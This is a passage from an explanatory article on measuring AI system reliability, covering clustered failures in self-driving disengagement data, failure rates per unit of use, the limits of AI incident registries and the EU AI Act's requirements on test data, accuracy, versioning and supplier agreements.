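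Failures that come in clusters can also look like a trend. Pan and colleagues fitted monthly rates to the Californian records of self-driving car disengagements. Waymo's rate appeared to fall by about 2 per cent a month, which looked like weak evidence of improvement under a simple model that treats disengagements as independent. But the monthly counts varied about twice as much as they would under that model. After correcting for this, the researchers could not distinguish Waymo's trend from no change. They could still do so for Cruise, whose rate fell by about 7 per cent a month.

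The operator also needs to divide failures by the amount of use. If complaints rise from 10 to 20 a month while conversations rise from 10,000 to 40,000, complaints per conversation have halved. Public registries of AI incidents, like those of agent failures, cannot be used to calculate such a rate. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (Zheng, Clark and colleagues, 2025) describes a registry with 878 reported incidents and explains that it cannot be used to calculate the probability of an incident, because nobody knows how many systems are in use or how many incidents go unreported.

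Proportions within such a registry are unreliable too, because the database draws mainly on news reports, and journalists are more likely to cover a death than a wrong answer. In an earlier part of the same collection, 29 of 72 reliability-related incidents (40 per cent) involved deaths or injuries, but this figure can't be used as an estimate of how often AI failures hurt someone.

### What European law requires

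The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that set health insurance prices for individuals. These duties now start in December 2027. The billing service would probably not count as high-risk.

Article 10 of the Act requires training, validation and test sets to be sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose and to take account of the particular geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use it. This comes close to requiring a test profile that resembles the operational profile, but the article does not make the provider estimate how often each kind of demand occurs. A provider could therefore include scanned letters in the test set but in the wrong proportion.

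Under Article 15, a high-risk system must reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and perform consistently throughout its life. The provider must state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The Act sets no maximum failure rate and requires no confidence bound, so stating an accuracy score of 98 per cent could meet the disclosure requirement without supporting a claim like Zhao's.

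The Act requires the technical documentation to identify the system's version and its relation to earlier ones, along with the versions of relevant software or firmware. Providers must also collect and analyse data on how the system performs after its release. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, in which the provider shows that the system meets the Act's requirements. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance or changes the intended purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider defined and documented in advance do not count as substantial.

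A company that builds a high-risk system on someone else's hosted model can keep this documentation accurate only if it knows when the model changes. The Act requires a written agreement between the company, as provider, and its suppliers on the information and technical access it needs. The company can use that agreement to demand a dated version of the model and notice of every update.
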